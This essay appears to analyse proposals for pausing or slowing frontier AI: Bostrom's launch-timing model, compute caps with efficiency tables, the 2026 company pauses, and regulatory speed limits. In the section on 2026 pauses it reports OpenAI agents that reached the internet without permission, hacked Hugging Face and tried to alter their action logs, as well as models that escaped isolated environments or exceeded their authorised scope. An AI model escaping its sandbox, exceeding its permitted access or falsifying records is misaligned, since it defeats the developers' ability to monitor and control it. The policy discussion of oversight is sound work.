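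Häggström's most serious objection is about consent. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The example doesn't refute Bostrom's calculation, because Bostrom thinks the prize is centuries of life, but the driver does at least ask the passengers. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he is shocked that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

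Replying to a similar criticism in the comments, Bostrom said that a surgeon can work out the odds and still leave the decision to the patient. But surgery affects one patient, who can refuse it, while one launch date would apply to everybody. Bostrom's model shows how much people might disagree about that date. With the numbers from the example, a person who expects to live another ten years should want to launch after about four months, at a risk of 48 per cent. A person who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 per cent. Bostrom suggests giving extra weight to people who are worse off, including the old and the sick, which would bring the date forward. The young would then face a much higher risk than they would choose.

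Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the share of people who die. By the simple calculation, a launch that was certain to kill 97 per cent of humanity would then be justified as long as the survivors lived for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that expected years of life can't be the only thing that matters, even if we consider only existing people.

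Bostrom limits what he claims for the paper. He says that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, and that it may be one part of a more complicated ethical theory. He had also planned to analyse the best date for reducing existential risk, but left that for future work that "might never get done". He adds that his models don't by themselves support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which a writer defends a modest claim when challenged but leaves readers with a bolder one. He fears that policymakers will take the paper literally. The paper gives them some reason to, because its conclusion states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate comparison.

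### If takeoff lasts only months

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its competitors. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that the lead is only "a small number of months". In the example where the best pause is 1.3 years, pausing for a three-month lead would reduce the risk from about 30 to 22 per cent, while the full pause would reduce it to 15. If the developer waited longer than its lead, a less careful competitor could launch first.

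A fast takeoff would make the timing even harder. The model assumes that people can leave AGI unused until they choose to launch it, but a company can use AGI for its own research without releasing it. If that research produced a much more capable successor within months, the tests on the first system might no longer apply, and the company might have reached superintelligence during what it called a pause. To be useful, the pause would have to cover the company's own use of AGI to improve AI, which its competitors would be most afraid to give up.

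Faster research could also shorten the wait. If AI made safety research ten times faster, 1.3 years of work would take about seven weeks, which is within a lead of a few months. But the AI systems doing the research would already have to be trustworthy, or people would have to check their results at the same pace. If checking still took a year, the pause would have to last a year. For a pause that long, the leading developers would have to stop together. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors confirm that their biggest data centres are idle. The two countries would probably need to negotiate the terms before AGI arrived, because a takeoff of a few months could be over before they reached an agreement.

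## Would a harder problem be easier to slow down?

Progress toward AGI would be easier to slow down if AGI needed an enormous amount of compute, since only a few companies could then build it and governments could watch them. If AGI depends on one insight that needs little compute to apply, limits on hardware would be much less effective once the idea spread. Today's leading systems are expensive, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work. But most of the pauses lasted only weeks, and better algorithms could weaken even a strict limit on compute within a few years.

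### Who would have to stop?

Large data centres are hard to hide because they use as much electricity as a city and need chips that only a few companies make. The physicist Anthony Aguirre relies on this in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which proposes legal caps on the computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system. Security features inside the chips, like those in modern phones, would back the caps, and governments could enforce them through the chip makers. A cap on training alone would not be enough, because a company that already had AGI could put millions of copies to work.

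Governments would have to watch far more people if building AGI took a new insight but little computing power. If Steven Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a brain-like AGI, anyone with a good home computer could build one after reading how. Secrecy might delay this, but nobody knows which researchers to watch before the discovery, and afterwards the idea could be short enough to send in an email. Limits on hardware would still reduce the number of copies each person could run.

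If AGI requires many slow steps, the work is spread over thousands of people in different companies and universities. A pause at one company stops only its own share, and the others can continue from published results. But no single leak would reveal everything needed to build AGI, and governments would have longer to negotiate.

### What a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would permit

Suppose governments banned training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after one year a developer could train a model within the limit that would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods. After *n* years, the limit would permit the equivalent of 10²⁶ × 3*ⁿ* FLOP.

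| Years after the limit begins | Equivalent in today's FLOP, 3-fold yearly improvement | Equivalent in today's FLOP, 6-fold yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 7.8 × 10²⁹ |

A common estimate is that training efficiency has tripled each year in recent years. Chan and colleagues assume that it doubles every 4.5 months, which is close to sixfold a year. If efficiency triples each year, developers could match Grok 4 within the limit after about 18 months, and a run almost 50 times larger than Grok 4's after five years. If it grows sixfold each year, they could match Grok 4 after 11 months, and a run about 1,600 times larger after five years.

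To keep the limit equally strict for five years, governments would have to lower it to about 4 × 10²³ FLOP in the slower case and 1.3 × 10²² in the faster one. An Nvidia H100 can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second during training. At that rate, a three-month run at the original limit needs about 32,000 chips, while a run at the lowered limit needs about 130 in the slower case and 4 in the faster one. Inspectors can find a building that holds 32,000 chips, but they can't search every office that could hold four.

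The limit might last longer than the table suggests. Most of the past efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could explain came from changes that help more at larger scale, and a limit would stop training runs from getting larger. One estimate is that efficiency for small models improves only 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would permit the equivalent of about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after five years, only about 1.5 times what Grok 4 used. But a limit on training doesn't cover improvements from giving a finished model better tools or more time to reason. AI that did most AI research might also push the rate above sixfold a year.

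In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a much stricter solution, a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. Nobody could own more than about eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Publishing research on more efficient AI methods would be illegal, and governments would have to be ready to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. The example shows why they want to restrict research as well as chips. The restriction on research is also the hardest part of the ban to enforce, because people can do some of that research with a pen and paper.

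### What the companies stopped in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, had committed it to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

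Five months later, an accident gave companies a reason to stop anyway. OpenAI had told about 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to alter the records of their actions.

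| Date announced or reported | Company | What it stopped or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Trial-and-error training of its latest models for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run on hold until 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic | External cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October |
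| 28 September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

*Path to Astra* describes OpenAI's August pauses, and *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes Anthropic's. OpenAI paused again in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates this to 2 September, but the Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits an 11-day pause that ended on 1 October.

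OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them break out of their isolated environments and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its monitoring and barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models. It announced this on 23 October, a day after METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. So developers can find and fix particular security faults during a short pause, though perhaps not all of them. Eleven days is far too short to work out whether a model has the goals its developers intended.

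Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had a similarly limited effect. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, which thezvi mentions in *AI #196*. The public therefore waited a month or two longer for a better model.

Anthropic's November delay is different because the company decided, without an accident prompting it, that it needed better security and alignment before training its next generation of models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on safety and security, and that more than 100 others will follow. Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay. Anthropic also released two new models that month,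 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian news site Actualno.

Even if all of Anthropic's progress had stopped for six weeks, the effect would have been modest. With time horizons doubling every four months, the company's best model at any later date would have a time horizon about a fifth shorter than without the pause.

### Speed limits instead of stops

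In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI progress without halting it. The September essay links to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from AI company employees. His reasons are AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents like the one behind that attack could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

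His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from such weak models. He compares studying the dangers then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk. This assumes safety research would go quickly. If it removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year, two years would lower a 50 per cent risk only to about 40 per cent. Halving the risk in two years would require removing 29 per cent of the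 remaining risk each year.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes five principles for a law. They cover risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, safety standards that rise with a model's abilities, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and regulators could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security research.

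The waiting period would set a minimum for what Ord calls generation time. If each model doubled the efficiency of the one before, a 90-day minimum would allow about 16-fold growth a year and a 14-day minimum about 67-million-fold growth, so the trial version by itself does almost nothing to limit growth. Training time would lower both figures. A company could also keep using its older models during the wait, or split one large advance into several too small to trigger the rule.

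Chan and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide their research budgets. Auditors might work inside the companies, as inspectors do at American nuclear plants. The group includes OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, but Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

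On the same day as Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold and, at the first threshold, that people could still monitor the model.

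Altman and Brockman want to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means as much uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely options, so lower is better.

Unlike a compute limit, a limit on capability doesn't weaken as algorithms improve. It would apply equally to a model trained in a giant data centre and one trained on a graphics card, if regulators knew that both existed. But it requires a good measure of capability. Perplexity could miss much of what a model gains when it learns to reason by trial and error after its initial training, which is why OpenAI would use it alongside other tests. Regulators also can't measure a model's capability until somebody has at least partly trained it, whereas they can count chips beforehand.

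### What builds up during a pause

Companies could keep installing chips while they weren't allowed to train larger models, which would create an overhang. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, a developer with a constant share of it would have about six times as many chips after a two-year pause. If algorithms also improved threefold a year, the developer's first training run after the pause could be equivalent to one 56 times as large as its last one before it, and people would face one large jump instead of two years of smaller ones.

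This is a strong objection to a pause that ends on a fixed date. Governments could reduce the problem by limiting the supply of new chips or by making companies scale up their training runs gradually afterwards. A limit on the growth of capabilities would also help if it stayed in force after the pause. At the same rate of chip growth, a six-week delay creates a much smaller overhang of about 11 per cent more chips.

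Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. However, doctors and scientists can keep using existing models while a company delays the next one, so the loss depends on how much the new model would have added.

### Would competitors stop too?

A long pause puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. Altman and Brockman say that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that they often make safety decisions without knowing what other companies are doing. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

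Binding rules would be fairer to careful companies than voluntary pauses, but it matters who writes them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A leading company could benefit from rules that keep every company in its current position. Amodei agrees that self-regulation isn't enough. But Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except the one it favoured.

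The usual objection to any long American pause is that China would catch up. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A six-week delay would use up only a small part of an American lead of 6 to 12 months, but a two-year pause would use up all of it if Chinese companies continued at the same speed.

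thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push far beyond the American frontier by itself. If Chinese developers rely heavily on American ideas, slower American progress would also slow them. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 shows that they can follow closely, but it isn't good evidence about what they would do without anyone to follow. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China. These could preserve the lead if compute is the main obstacle, but would do much less if the obstacle is an idea.

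thezvi also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states would no longer apply. He would still have his other two reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, and thezvi says he gives no explanation for the latter.

### Could anyone check?

A complete stop would be easier to verify than a slowdown. Inspectors can tell from a data centre's power use whether it is idle. To verify a slowdown, they would also need to know whether the chips in a busy data centre are answering customers' questions or training a more powerful model. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to develop verification tools before they need them, increase oversight of data centres that do automated AI research, and prepare ways to shut down particular computing jobs.

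Embedded evaluators could see much of what chip counts miss, including better algorithms and the use of AI in research. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. But according to thezvi, companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees have, because they want to protect their trade secrets. METR had to leave out much of its best evidence about Anthropic for similar reasons. China would probably be even less willing to let American evaluators into its laboratories, so an international agreement would have to rely more on monitoring chips and power use. It would therefore work best if AGI needed a lot of compute.

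The two governments have at least begun to talk. On 25 September the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, according to Axios. Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and the next exchange was due by November. Neither limits what anyone may build. Sharing incident reports could still help the two sides agree on which dangers are real, and Chan and colleagues recommend it as a way to build confidence.

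President Trump opposes a slowdown. In late September he vowed never to "stifle" AI and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press and CBS News. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may improve the chances of a bill like the one Amodei wants. Trump could veto it, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him.
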